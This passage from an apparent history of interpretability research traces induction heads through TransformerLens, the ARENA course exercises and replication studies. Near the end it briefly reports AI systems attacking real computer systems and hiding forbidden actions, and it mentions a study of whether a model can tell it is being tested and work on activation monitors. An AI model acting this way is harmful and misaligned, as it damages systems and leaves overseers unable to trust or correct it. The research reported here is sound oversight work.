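The evidence for whole articles is thinner. Hohman and colleagues acknowledged that few researchers had tested them, that large publishers kept their usage figures private, and that laboratory results might not apply to ordinary reading. In one of the few public figures, the *New York Times* reported that only a fraction of its readers touched the interactive parts of an article, and it suggested that designers use fewer of them. Fred Hohman told Storybench that interactive techniques gave a "moderate boost" to how much information people retained. Matthew Conlen, who co-wrote the review, argued in a 2022 doctoral thesis, *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles*,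 that such articles can improve learning by encouraging active engagement, but noted a lack of evidence about how people use them in real-world settings.

Some Distill articles linked to notebooks, web pages where readers could rerun and change the authors' code. By Distill's own figures, more than 6,000 readers had opened one by August 2018, about 3 per cent of those who had viewed these articles. Opening a notebook is a weak sign of learning, since a reader may close it without running anything.

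None of this research tested the induction papers, so there is no direct evidence that their interactive figures helped anyone understand the circuit. The format may have mattered more to the few readers who wanted to do research themselves. Three per cent is a small share of a general audience, but 6,000 people would be many potential recruits for a field as young as interpretability. Distill's editors hoped to lead such readers in easy steps from an article to a diagram, then to a notebook, and finally to their own experiments.

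### The dispute over review and insularity

The strongest criticism of this route is that it overlooked existing research. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a community that had been studying the inner workings of language models since about 2016. It had a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018 and a dedicated track at the main computational linguistics conference by 2020. By 2019 its members had linked particular attention heads to syntax, in some cases with causal tests, and had debated at length whether attention patterns explain a model's predictions.

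Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" while working on vision models. At the time, most interpretability research on images used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classification. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from these maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the approach was new in vision. But when the Circuits researchers turned to language in 2021, others in that field already had similar goals and methods.

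Mechanistic interpretability researchers rarely met language researchers, many of whom did not know the new community existed. Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the community shared most of its work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and seldom on arXiv or at academic conferences. Some of its members opposed publishing at all because they feared the results would speed up dangerous AI.

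One consequence was misplaced credit. A popular guide to the field attributed activation patching, in which a researcher copies internal activity from one run of a model into another, to a 2022 paper, although two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Another is that popular tutorials often begin their account of research on language models in 2021 or 2022, so beginners meet induction heads near the start. This makes the result look more foundational than it would in a history starting in 2016.

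The criticism applies less to the discovery itself. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the work on induction heads with going beyond descriptions of individual heads to explain how pairs of heads interact. Olsson and colleagues also discussed earlier reports of previous-token heads, and of attention patterns in translation that resembled their own examples. A beginner is more likely to miss the older debate about how far attention patterns can be trusted as explanations.

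Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made harsher criticisms in a series of blog posts, the "Engineer's Interpretability Sequence", which he discussed on the podcast AXRP (2023). He accused interpretability researchers in AI safety of cherry-picking results, renaming or reinventing existing ideas, and spending too much time on toy problems with methods that were unlikely to scale. He also called the research valuable and foundational to his own thinking. When a reader defended reframing old ideas, Casper replied that it could also do harm, and that in the cases he had discussed it looked like redundant work done in isolation.

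Defenders of the route usually point to speed. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center explains in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers. Machine learning has also moved from journals towards preprints. The argument from speed suits short updates better than the 2022 induction paper, which was already a long, carefully written study when it appeared on the web. Putting it on arXiv straight away would have taken little extra work.

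Others dispute that the field is still so isolated. In a reply published by Transformer, a reader pointed out that most participants in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, publish at major conferences. That is a fair objection to a general charge of avoiding review, but Saphra and Wiegreffe's criticism is narrower. They found that mechanistic interpretability researchers had begun submitting to general machine-learning conferences but still neglected the specialist language venues. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote both induction papers, conceded this at a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023. The language conferences' restrictions on preprints, which the organizers have since lifted, had been one deterrent.

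The groups now work together more often. In August 2025, Anthropic and Goodfire organized a meeting of academic and industry researchers on the next five years of interpretability. Potts (2025) drafted *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* for that meeting, as a response to sceptics of the whole field, and posted it publicly for discussion. A month later, the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). Its co-authors include three Anthropic researchers, Nanda and Casper.

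## How did TransformerLens let outsiders find induction heads themselves?

Anthropic's researchers studied induction heads in unreleased models with an internal tool called Garcon, so readers of the two papers could not repeat the experiments on the same models. In 2022 Neel Nanda, who had left Anthropic, began an open-source library that does much the same thing for public models, which he later named TransformerLens. A beginner can use it to find an induction head in GPT-2 with a few dozen lines of code.

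### Anthropic's internal tool

*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a short article released with the framework paper, described a tool of the same name. Researchers usually study small models in a notebook, but that doesn't work when a model is too large for one computer. Garcon loaded the model onto a server, spread it over as many processors as it needed, and let researchers connect from a notebook.

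Each model had named "probe points". A researcher could attach a function to any of them to read or replace an activation (a value the model computes while processing a text). The function ran on the server, so it could go through millions of texts and send back only a summary.

The code was only about 1,000 lines long, but it relied on Anthropic's own model code and infrastructure, and Elhage and colleagues did not release it. They invited other AI labs that wanted to build something similar to get in touch, which was little help to students or independent researchers.

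### From EasyTransformer to TransformerLens

Nanda became one of those independent researchers. In a note on TransformerLens's main page, he recalls being "extremely frustrated" by the public tools. There was plenty of software for running and training language models, but very little for examining their internals. He wrote his own library, borrowing heavily from Garcon's interface, and first called it EasyTransformer. The code repository dates from 26 August 2022, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. The library had been renamed by 25 December 2022, the date of the earliest release on piwheels' *transformer-lens* page.

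Outsiders had found induction heads before TransformerLens existed. Adam Scherlis and Tom Lieberum reported their replications in March 2022. Nanda's library made such work quick. In its early package description on PyPI, *TransformerLens*, he wrote that he wanted to keep the gap between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result as small as possible.

The first of the library's two basic functions is a cache. A single command runs the model on a text and saves all its internal activations. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* does this for a 33-token sentence in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2. The first layer's attention weights are a block of 12 × 33 × 33 numbers, with one grid for each of the 12 heads.

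The second is the hook, a function that the user attaches to a named point in the model, much like one of Garcon's probes. When the model reaches that point, it passes the activation to the hook and continues with whatever the hook returns. If the hook returns nothing, the activation doesn't change. One hook in the demo ablates a first-layer head by setting its value vectors to zero. The ablation takes about ten lines of code and raises the model's loss on the sentence from 3.999 to 4.117.

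Garcon's designers had chosen not to save everything by default because a large model produces too much data. This is rarely a problem in a model the size of GPT-2 small, so Nanda could offer the more convenient design of saving everything.

### Models to practise on

Users also needed suitable models, so Nanda, inspired by the framework paper, trained 12 toy models with one to four layers. Each depth has one attention-only model and two models with MLPs that use different activation functions. He trained each model on 22 billion tokens, 80 per cent web text and 20 per cent Python code. Models of the same depth started from the same random weights and received the data in the same order, which makes them easier to compare.

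The library includes about 200 snapshots of each model taken during training, so a user can watch induction heads form in the two-layer model and use the one-layer model as a control. Connor Kissane used TransformerLens to replicate part of the 2022 paper's phase-change result, and the project links to his notebook.

TransformerLens could also load Stanford University's replications of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, with 600 snapshots from each training run. Stanford trained the models from five random starting points. Anthropic had trained each of its models only once, so these replications let outsiders check whether a result depended on chance in training.

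### Finding a head in GPT-2 small

The demo looks for induction heads in four steps:

1. Draw 50 tokens at random and repeat them once, which gives a sequence of 100 tokens. The demo uses ten such sequences.
2. Run the model and plot its loss at each position. During the first copy the model can only guess, so the loss is very high. It falls sharply at the halfway point, which means that the model is using the repetition.
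3. Examine where each head attends. An attention pattern is a grid with a row for each position that attends and a column for each position it can attend to. During the second copy, the earlier occurrence of the current token is 50 places back, and the token that followed it is 49 places back. An induction head therefore produces a diagonal stripe, 49 places from the main diagonal.
4. Average the attention weights along the stripe for each of the model's 144 heads.

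The average is the induction score. If A(i, j) is the weight that a head at position i puts on position j, then:

induction score = (1/50) × [A(51, 2) + A(52, 3) + … + A(100, 51)]

(The demo's code also includes A(50, 1), which comes from the last token of the first copy and has nothing to do with induction. With 51 terms in the average, this makes a difference of at most about 0.02.)

A shorter sequence shows how the arithmetic works. Suppose the tokens are "fig", "oak", "sun" and "tin", repeated once. The right place to attend is now three positions back:

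| Position | Token | Token to attend to | Weight from an induction head | Weight if attention is even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | fig | oak (position 2) | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 6 | oak | sun (position 3) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| 7 | sun | tin (position 4) | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| 8 | tin | fig (position 5) | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Average | | | 0.88 | 0.16 |

The last column is for a head that spreads its attention evenly over all the positions available to it. A previous-token head would score close to zero, because it puts almost all its weight one position back.

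The score expected by chance falls as the sequence gets longer. With 50 tokens repeated once, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) puts chance at about 0.011 in a similar test of eight small public models. The best head in each model scored between 0.869 and 0.978, so a beginner testing one of these models is unlikely to miss it.

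The demo singles out head 5 in layer 5 (counting from zero) of GPT-2 small for its extremely high score. It then repeats the search in DistilGPT-2, a compressed version with half as many layers, changing only the model's name in the code.

### What the score leaves out

The induction score covers only half of the behavioural definition of an induction head. It measures where a head attends, but the definition also requires the head to raise the logit of the token it attends to. Olsson and colleagues found heads that attend to the right token but lower its logit. These heads would score well even though they are not induction heads.

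The score also gives no information about mechanism, so running the demo does not establish that GPT-2 small contains the two-head circuit from the framework paper.

A high score also doesn't mean that the model depends on the head. Saldaña Ulloa removed the top-scoring head from each of the eight models and tested how well they could still continue copied text. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, the effect was about four standard deviations larger than the average effect of removing a random head. In GPT-2 small, removing the top head, which scored 0.935, had no significant effect, possibly because other heads do the same job.

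Users can also test the mechanism with TransformerLens, but that takes a different experiment. In a January 2023 tutorial, the LessWrong user StefanHex, then in a training programme for AI safety researchers, used activation patching on the prompt "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex", which the model should continue with "Hart". StefanHex also ran the model on altered prompts, such as one with "Carroll" in place of "Hart", and copied activations from one run into the other to see which ones changed the prediction.

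In GPT-2 the information moved across several layers and was hard to follow, so StefanHex switched to one of Nanda's two-layer models. In that model, a first-layer head copied information about "Alex" to the position of "Hart", and a second-layer head then carried "Hart" to the end of the prompt. This is the circuit from the framework paper. Another first-layer head seemed to support a second version of it, which probably relied on positions. StefanHex had not yet confirmed this and planned to use the weights to check how the heads were connected.

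The tutorial is advertised as teaching practical interpretability research in a weekend. The induction score takes minutes, which may be why it became the more common way to identify induction heads.

### A shared measure

The library's score is a simpler version of the one in the 2022 paper, where Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 random tokens four times. Later researchers could use the library's version unchanged, as Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt did in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), which challenges the importance of induction heads for few-shot accuracy. They used TransformerLens to score every head in 12 models on 50 random tokens repeated once, and averaged the results over 1,000 sequences.

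This makes the dispute easier to follow, since the critics did not redefine induction heads to dismiss them. But the score's gaps also affect the critics' arguments. A head that matches words by meaning, as Olsson and colleagues proposed for large models, could be useful in ordinary text but score poorly on random tokens, where there is no meaning to match.

Researchers must still decide how high a head must score to count as an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt took the top-scoring 2 per cent of heads in each model, which is about one head in their smallest model and 24 in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Such a rule always labels some heads as induction heads, however low their scores are.

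### How widely people use it

Most of the available figures on TransformerLens come from sites that track open-source software. On 22 May 2024, Ecosyste.ms recorded 954 stars, which are bookmarks by GitHub users. By late September that year, Snyk's *transformer-lens* page showed 1,418 stars and 90 contributors. On 17 April 2026, DepScope's *transformer_lens* page showed 19,775 downloads a week. Automated systems download packages repeatedly, so probably far fewer people use the library.

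The amount of other software that depends on TransformerLens is a better sign of its use. On a 2025 fundraising page on Manifund, a site where donors support individual projects, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali wrote that more than 500 public GitHub repositories relied on the library, including some from Meta and Redwood Research. He was urging people to donate, but others can check a count of public repositories. On the same page, Callum McDougall called the library invaluable in creating ARENA, a training course in AI safety.

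No comparable count of papers is available. The gallery on the project's main page lists eight pieces of research, all from 2023, and Nanda co-wrote five of them. The gallery is a showcase that nobody has kept up to date, so it is weak evidence of how many researchers use the library now.

Despite this use, the library has depended on a few people and short grants. Bryce Meyer received $90,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in April 2024 to maintain it for a year, according to Longterm Wiki's *Year-long stipend to work as the primary maintainer of TransformerLens*. The 2025 appeal was for up to $30,000 more. Nanda, who had not worked on the library for some time, paid for two months of Meyer's work. Jonah Larson took over as primary maintainer in February 2026.

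### TransformerBridge and the alternatives

TransformerLens originally ran every model on its own single implementation of the transformer, so the demo could switch from GPT-2 to DistilGPT-2 by changing a name. But whenever a company released a model with a new architecture, someone had to rewrite that architecture to fit. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, called this the biggest problem with earlier versions and acknowledged that support for new models had lagged behind the field.

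Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, replaces this design with TransformerBridge, which keeps the original code from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, and adds hooks to it through an adapter for each architecture. Version 2 supported about 200 models, while version 3.0 supported about 9,000 at launch, across 48 architectures. It could not yet spread a model over several processors, as the old loader could. Larson intends to remove the old loader in the next major version.

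The new version also leaves a model's weights unaltered by default. The old loader simplified them, which changed some internal activations but not the predictions. Attention patterns should stay the same, so induction scores from the two versions should agree, but other measurements in older notebooks may differ.

By the time of this release, researchers had alternatives. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) introduced nnsight, a library for reading and changing the activations of open models, and NDIF, a service that runs large models remotely and shares them between users. NDIF is closer to Garcon than TransformerLens is, because researchers don't need the hardware to run the model. An undated comparison on SourcePulse lists about 2,000 stars for TransformerLens and 626 for nnsight. Anthropic did not release Garcon in 2021, but in May 2025 it released tools for tracing circuits in open models.

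### Did the tool steer the research?

TransformerLens made it easiest for newcomers to study attention heads in small, old models. It split the weights of each attention layer by head, so studying one head took a single line of code. According to the original demo, models above about 7 billion parameters needed several processors, which the library did not yet support. The main examples used GPT-2 small, and the quick-start instructions still loaded GPT-2 in 2026.

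But researchers had reasons to choose small models before the library existed. The framework paper was about attention-only models with at most two layers. Small models also run on free hardware, and Nanda argued that many important problems didn't need larger ones. On the podcast AXRP in February 2023, he added that he was less worried about publishing work on small models because it seemed less likely to help companies build more powerful ones.

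On the same podcast, Nanda said there was not much data on whether findings in small models carry over to large ones. His main example of one that did was the induction head, but a single example is weak evidence that other circuits will carry over. So the result helped justify studying toy models, which then made induction heads easy for newcomers to find.

Researchers could use TransformerLens to study larger models and individual neurons, as well as small models and attention heads. Yin and Steinhardt used its induction score in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and two of the eight works in the project's gallery are about individual neurons. Nobody has measured what people would have studied without the library, but it most likely strengthened a preference the field already had.

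*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), one of the works in the gallery, introduced ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits automatically. ACDC treats the model as a network of components and goes through the connections between them, replacing the signal along each one with the signal from a different prompt. If the output barely changes, ACDC deletes the connection. The connections that remain are the proposed circuit.

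To test whether ACDC worked, the researchers needed behaviours that people already understood. They used five with known circuits and added induction in a small attention-only model. Two of the five came from GPT-2 small, and a third, completing Python documentation, came from one of Nanda's four-layer toy models. The other two came from tiny transformers built to run a known program.

One of the GPT-2 tasks was to complete a sentence in which, say, John and Mary go to a shop and Mary then gives a bottle of milk to someone. The model should answer "John". The TransformerLens demo uses the same task and includes a note that GPT-2 small has a built-in preference for "John" over "Mary", about a third as large as the effect of the circuit itself. Using only one pair of names can therefore mislead researchers, even in a standard test on a familiar model.

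Testing ACDC on known circuits was reasonable, since the researchers had no other way to check its answers. But in 2023 almost all the known circuits in language models came from small models, so success on these tasks could not show that ACDC would work on a large one. The researchers would have faced the same shortage of known circuits with any other library.

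## How did finding induction heads become a standard exercise?

The exercise began in December 2021, when Anthropic published a set of problems alongside the framework paper. In these, the learner writes out an induction head's weights by hand. Once public tools existed, teachers instead had learners find an induction head in a trained model. By 2023 this was a compulsory part of Callum McDougall's training course, ARENA.

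### Writing the weights by hand

Anthropic's researchers had used the problems to check their own understanding of transformers, down to individual weights. In the first problem, the learner combines two previous-token heads in successive layers to copy information from two tokens back. Each head can copy four numbers. The first copies all four from the previous token, while the second copies three from the previous token and one that the first head has already moved. Seven of the pair's eight numbers therefore come from the previous token and one comes from the token before that.

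The learner then builds an induction head in two ways. The longer problem comes first and builds the position-based circuit, in which the induction head moves a copied position forward by one. The problem assumes that the model encodes position n as pairs of numbers, cos(αn) and sin(αn). Moving forward one place rotates each pair by the angle α:

cos(α(n + 1)) = cos α cos(αn) − sin α sin(αn)

sin(α(n + 1)) = sin α cos(αn) + cos α sin(αn)

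The learner writes this rotation into the matrices that determine where the head attends.

The other version of the circuit uses a previous-token head. Anthropic presented it as an alternative for models whose value vectors contain no position information, so heads have no positions to copy. Later courses taught this version as the standard one.

Solving these problems shows that a transformer could run the algorithm, but the learner needs a trained model to find out whether training produces such a circuit.

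### Bootcamps, videos and diagrams

In 2022, Redwood Research taught programmers to build transformers from scratch at its Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB). The ARENA course grew out of that bootcamp, according to *ARENA*, a web page by someone who worked through the course in a study group. In the winter of 2022–23, Redwood also ran REMIX, a research programme whose participants tried to explain particular behaviours of small language models.

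Jacob Hilton's *Deep Learning Curriculum*, a self-study course, includes an exercise on finding the induction heads in GPT-2. One learner described doing the exercise in a 2023 blog post, *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*. The learner spent about eight hours on it, mostly on ARENA's material on the same topic. They examined attention patterns and then calculated how much each head contributed to the model's prediction.

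Nanda made material that learners could watch or read without having to produce anything themselves. When he appeared on AXRP in February 2023, the host said that he was making resources to help build the field. In the video *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, he discussed the 2022 paper with Charles Frye of Full Stack Deep Learning, for people who had not read it. He thought making such videos was far more useful for the effort than writing papers. He also wrote a long glossary, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, and advised readers to move on whenever one of his many tangents confused them.

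McDougall's illustrated guide, *Induction heads*, was circulating by January 2023. He wrote it because he thought people could easily feel they understood the circuit without being able to explain the details. The reader studies one large diagram that follows the vectors through both heads. The notation matches TransformerLens rather than the Anthropic papers, to help people using the library. One beginner commented that they had read the paper, watched a video and started on the notebooks, but needed this guide to get a feel for how the heads work together.

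University students have also studied the result. Demidov and Goswami (2024) explained the circuit in *Induction*, on a course website run by David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University. They provided a notebook that displays the attention heads of a small model, so the reader can try different texts and identify the induction head. Demidov found the token-loss difference hard to relate to concrete tasks and welcomed later work that used few-shot accuracy. Goswami doubted that experiments on simple tasks could show how the heads form for more complex ones.

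McDougall was right that the details are easy to get wrong. In their intuitive explanation, Demidov and Goswami say the previous-token head searches for an earlier copy of the current token, although their more technical account is correct. *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, an unofficial explainer for the ARENA course, describes the match correctly at first but later describes the induction head as looking for an earlier token with "the same predecessor" as the current one. In the Dursley example, the head would then attend from the second "urs" to the first, because "D" comes before both, and the model would produce "Dursurs".

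### How the exercise became compulsory

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) reported that its second round, in May and June 2023, lasted six weeks and covered neural networks, transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, and training at scale.

The course outline set aside eight days for transformers and interpretability. In the four compulsory days, participants built and trained a transformer, then used TransformerLens to find induction heads in a two-layer model. For the other four, they chose among further exercises, including a circuit in GPT-2 small, models trained on toy tasks and Anthropic's work on superposition (ARENA).

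The exercise kept its place as the course grew. In *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, a learner's account on a Japanese technology company's blog, Kaieda (2026) lists 12 sets of exercises in the interpretability chapter. The first is building a transformer, and the second is the introduction to mechanistic interpretability, which includes induction heads. The repository's front page still describes everything after these two as optional, though Kaieda suspected that the page might be out of date.

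Most people who use the material never attend the course. ARENA published it for self-study because it had far more applicants than places. By 12 August 2026 the repository had 1,223 stars and 777 forks (other users' copies), according to Kaieda. Other organisations also direct beginners there. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, has a blog post called *Understanding Transformers Induction Heads* that introduces an article on finding the heads with TransformerLens. The article recommends ARENA for a deeper introduction.

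### Inside the current notebook

The ARENA notebook has four parts. The learner begins by loading GPT-2 small, splitting text into tokens, saving the model's activations and drawing its attention patterns.

Next, the learner searches for induction heads in a smaller model with two layers of 12 heads and no MLPs. The method is much like the TransformerLens demo's, but the learner has to write the function for the induction score, and learns to recognise heads that attend mainly to the current token or to the start of the text. Counting from zero, heads 4 and 10 in layer 1 usually score highly, and head 7 in layer 0 is a prominent previous-token head, according to arena-in-12-weeks' *Introduction to mechanistic interpretability*, an unofficial companion to the notebook. The companion also suggests shuffling the second copy as a control, to check that the induction pattern weakens.

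In the third part, the learner measures what the heads contribute. Direct logit attribution calculates how much each component adds to the logit of the correct token. It misses the indirect contribution of a previous-token head, so the learner also ablates heads to see how much worse the model predicts the second copy.

Finally, the learner looks for the circuit in the weights by checking that they produce the copying and matching described in the framework paper, and by calculating that paper's scores for how strongly one head reads another's output.

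These calculations involve very large tables. The model's vocabulary has 50,278 tokens, so a table of every token's effect on every logit has about 2.5 billion entries. But each head works with only 64 dimensions, so the learner can store the table as the product of two narrow matrices with about 6.4 million entries in total.

By the end of the exercise, the learner has repeated most of the framework paper's argument on a small scale and added an ablation test. Someone who stops halfway has much weaker evidence. The companion's 12-week plan requires only the first two parts, up to the induction score, and leaves ablation and analyzing the weights as a next step.

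The companion warns that the score does not show what a head writes or whether the model needs it. It also warns that a head's label depends on the text. For example, head 4 in layer 1 can look like an induction head on repeated tokens but attend mostly to the first token in ordinary prose. It adds that copying exact tokens is only one kind of in-context learning. *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp* likewise calls an attention pattern a clue rather than proof.

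The design of the practice model is a less obvious limitation. The model adds position information to the queries and keys but not to the values, which makes induction heads form two to three times earlier in training. McDougall writes in his guide that this also rules out the position-based version of the circuit unless the model learns to compute positions, and he knew of no evidence that models do this to form induction heads. Learners therefore find the previous-token circuit in a model that could hardly have formed the main alternative, so the exercise shows that the textbook mechanism exists but not how common it is in other models.

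### Why this result suited teaching

ARENA describes how it chooses and writes exercises in *How ARENA course material gets made*. An interpretability exercise should normally concern an active area of research and contain several distinct ideas. The course has no exercises on causal tracing, a method for locating where a model stores facts, partly because few researchers were still working on it and because students would spend their time carefully executing one exact procedure.

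After choosing a topic, an exercise writer usually starts from existing code, replicates the main results and divides the work into small functions that each test one idea. Induction heads suit this approach well because drawing an attention pattern, computing a score, removing a head and multiplying two matrices are separate tasks, each with a result the learner can check before going on. The introductory exercises were also meant to teach TransformerLens, which gives ARENA a reason to keep them even if research on induction heads slows down.

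The other well-known examples are harder to use as a first exercise, or further removed from language models.

In **indirect object identification**, GPT-2 small must predict that Mary gave the milk to John. The published circuit has 26 attention heads, and some of them are induction heads and previous-token heads, so it helps to study those first. In the arena-in-12-weeks lesson on the task, learners write pairs of prompts, define a measure that compares the logits of the two names, and copy activations from one prompt to the other. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* also walks users through this analysis. This analysis teaches more about research on real models than the two-layer exercise does, but beginners can't check their answer by looking for a single stripe.

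**Modular addition** is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. Researchers have worked out how a small transformer does it by turning numbers into sines and cosines and combining them with trigonometric identities. The explanation is unusually complete, but following it takes more mathematics, and the model has never processed ordinary text.

**Toy models of superposition** are even smaller. Kaieda describes watching the vectors for five features settle into a regular pentagon, and found that an ordinary processor was fast enough. This exercise takes as little compute as finding an induction head, and the result is as easy to see. But it is about how a network stores features, so it does not teach the learner to trace an algorithm through a language model.

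Induction heads also give beginners a good reason to care about a two-layer network. McDougall's guide calls the circuits "a pretty massive deal" and says there is some evidence that they account for most in-context learning in large models. However, the exercise doesn't test this claim, and a learner who has just found a head and seen the loss rise when it was removed may believe the claim more readily than the evidence warrants.

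The exercise can also use a larger model. Penzai, a library for studying neural networks, has a tutorial called *Induction heads* that finds them in a version of Google's Gemma with 7 billion parameters. The tutorial requires a processor with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, whereas Kaieda ran ARENA's interpretability exercises on a Mac and notes that a free online notebook is enough to get started.

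For many learners, the programming is the hard part. Kaieda could follow the mathematics but kept losing track of how the code rearranged multidimensional tables of numbers. Kaieda also worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, asking it questions and setting up further experiments. AI systems can now do much harder programming tasks than this exercise, so a finished notebook is weaker evidence of a learner's ability than it was in 2023.

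### Participants and outcomes

ARENA's in-person course is small. Its reports on three recent rounds give these figures:

| Round | Participants | Applications | Average enjoyment, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0 | 28 | about 330 | 9.3 |
| ARENA 6.0 | 27 | about 280 | 8.9 |
| ARENA 7.0 | 29 | about 370 | 9.7 |

The participant numbers and ratings come from ARENA's reports on its fifth, sixth and seventh rounds. The seventh-round report also gives the application figures, and it lists the sixth round's rating as 8.7 instead of 8.9.

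In the seventh round, held in January and February 2026, participants rated their ability in mechanistic interpretability at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.0 afterwards. Their confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.2 to 8.7. They estimated that they would have needed 3.2 weeks to learn the material from the week on transformers and interpretability on their own. ARENA concluded that the week had turned beginners into "competent practitioners".

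The surveys cannot support that conclusion. ARENA asked participants how capable they felt, and it did so on the last day, when enthusiasm was likely to be high. When it asked whether they had judged their earlier abilities correctly, roughly equal numbers said they had rated themselves too high, too low or about right. A test on an unfamiliar model would give better evidence. The week also covered about ten topics, so the surveys cannot show that the induction-head exercise in particular caused the improvement.

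The career figures have similar problems. At the end of the seventh round, four of the 29 participants were in recruitment processes for technical AI safety jobs, and one of the four said this was a direct result of the course. Another 24 were applying for full-time jobs in the field or planned to. These are mostly intentions, and ARENA had selected people partly for their likelihood of going into AI safety. Participants' confidence that this was the right career was already 8.3 out of 10 before the course, and it rose to 8.7.

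In its call for applicants to that round, ARENA (2025) said that former participants had joined research programmes such as MATS, gone to work at Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, or started their own organisations. It did not say how many. Even a full count would not show how many would have found such work anyway, since the course selects capable applicants and its name may help them when they apply elsewhere. Demand for the course was strong, with about 12 applications for each place in the seventh round.

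### Does the exercise still fit the work?

Two of the people who did most to spread the exercise have since changed their research priorities. Nanda, McDougall and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025) that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now tries to solve problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and measures its progress with experiments. Nanda explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, whose first example was Anthropic's study of whether a Claude model could tell that researchers were testing it.

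Six weeks after that announcement, Nanda, McDougall and Arthur Conmy, a third member of the team, spoke at ARENA's interpretability week, which still included induction heads.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which had discovered induction heads, announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully, by breaking it into components and describing how they interact. Over the previous year, Lindsey wrote, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of abstraction.

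Lindsey gave practical reasons. AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Newer models could also do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output was becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. The team wanted better monitors that inspect internal activations.

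Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field gave up too early on studying neurons and circuits directly. His working hypothesis is that most neurons are understandable, which he reports finding even in models with trillions of parameters. If he is right, detailed reverse-engineering has a better future than the two teams' decisions suggest, although his argument concerns neurons more than attention heads.

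The first three parts of the ARENA notebook are useful either way. Someone building a monitor has to save activations and check what they mean, and someone investigating an incident may need to edit activations and see how this affects the model's behaviour. Reading a complete circuit from the weights is less like what the two teams now do. ARENA has added material closer to that work, including exercises on simple classifiers that read a model's activations and a chapter on misaligned behaviour and reasoning models. In the order Kaieda recommends, learners still reach induction heads before any of this material.

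## Do these heads work the way newcomers are taught?

The two-head circuit is a good first description of induction heads in small models, but trained heads use information it leaves out. Redwood Research tested the circuit in a two-layer model much like the one in the ARENA notebook and found that the circuit recovered only 35 per cent of the heads' contribution to the model's predictions. In large models, researchers have found many heads that behave like induction heads but know much less about how those heads work.

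### Two replications from 2022

Olsson and colleagues printed two replications with their paper. Adam Scherlis tested the mechanism, while Tom Lieberum looked for the behaviour.

Scherlis reported that induction heads appeared reliably in Redwood's two-layer attention-only models, often as one previous-token head in the first layer and one induction head in the second. Redwood tested whether each head attends where the explanation predicts by replacing the head's attention scores with idealized ones. It scored the result on a scale from 0 per cent, where the model predicts as badly as it does without the head, to 100 per cent, where it predicts as well as it does with the real head.

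Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token recovered 99 per cent of the loss difference, so the head did almost exactly what its name suggests. The idealized induction head, which attended only to the first token of the text and to exact earlier matches, recovered about 65 per cent. Letting it match on two tokens in a row, such as "D" and "urs", added another 10 percentage points, but about a quarter of the benefit of the induction head's attention pattern was still missing.

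Lieberum applied the behavioural definition to GPT-2 and to GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and found likely induction heads mostly from the middle layers onwards. In one of these, head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL, the model read the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* twice, and almost every token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed it in the first. The behaviour therefore occurs in much larger models than Scherlis's, and in models that Anthropic did not train, but Lieberum did not test whether a previous-token head caused it.

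### Testing every claim at once

In December 2022, Redwood published a stricter test called causal scrubbing. The researcher states a hypothesis about which activations matter for a behaviour and what each one depends on. They then replace everything that should be irrelevant under that hypothesis with values from another, randomly chosen text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict as well as before.

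Redwood's model had two layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. The researchers identified two induction heads in the second layer and a previous-token head in the first. They used web passages ending in tokens after which induction tends to help more than word-pair statistics. They did not check whether it would help in each passage.

The intact model's loss on these passages was 0.160. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on other texts raised it to 0.213. If L is the loss under a hypothesis, the share of the difference that the hypothesis recovers is:

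recovered share = (0.213 − L) / (0.213 − 0.160)

A loss of 0.1865, halfway between the two, would count as 50 per cent.

The textbook circuit makes three claims, which Redwood tested separately. In the Dursley example they are:

- The query at the second "urs" depends only on the token "urs". This recovered 51 per cent.
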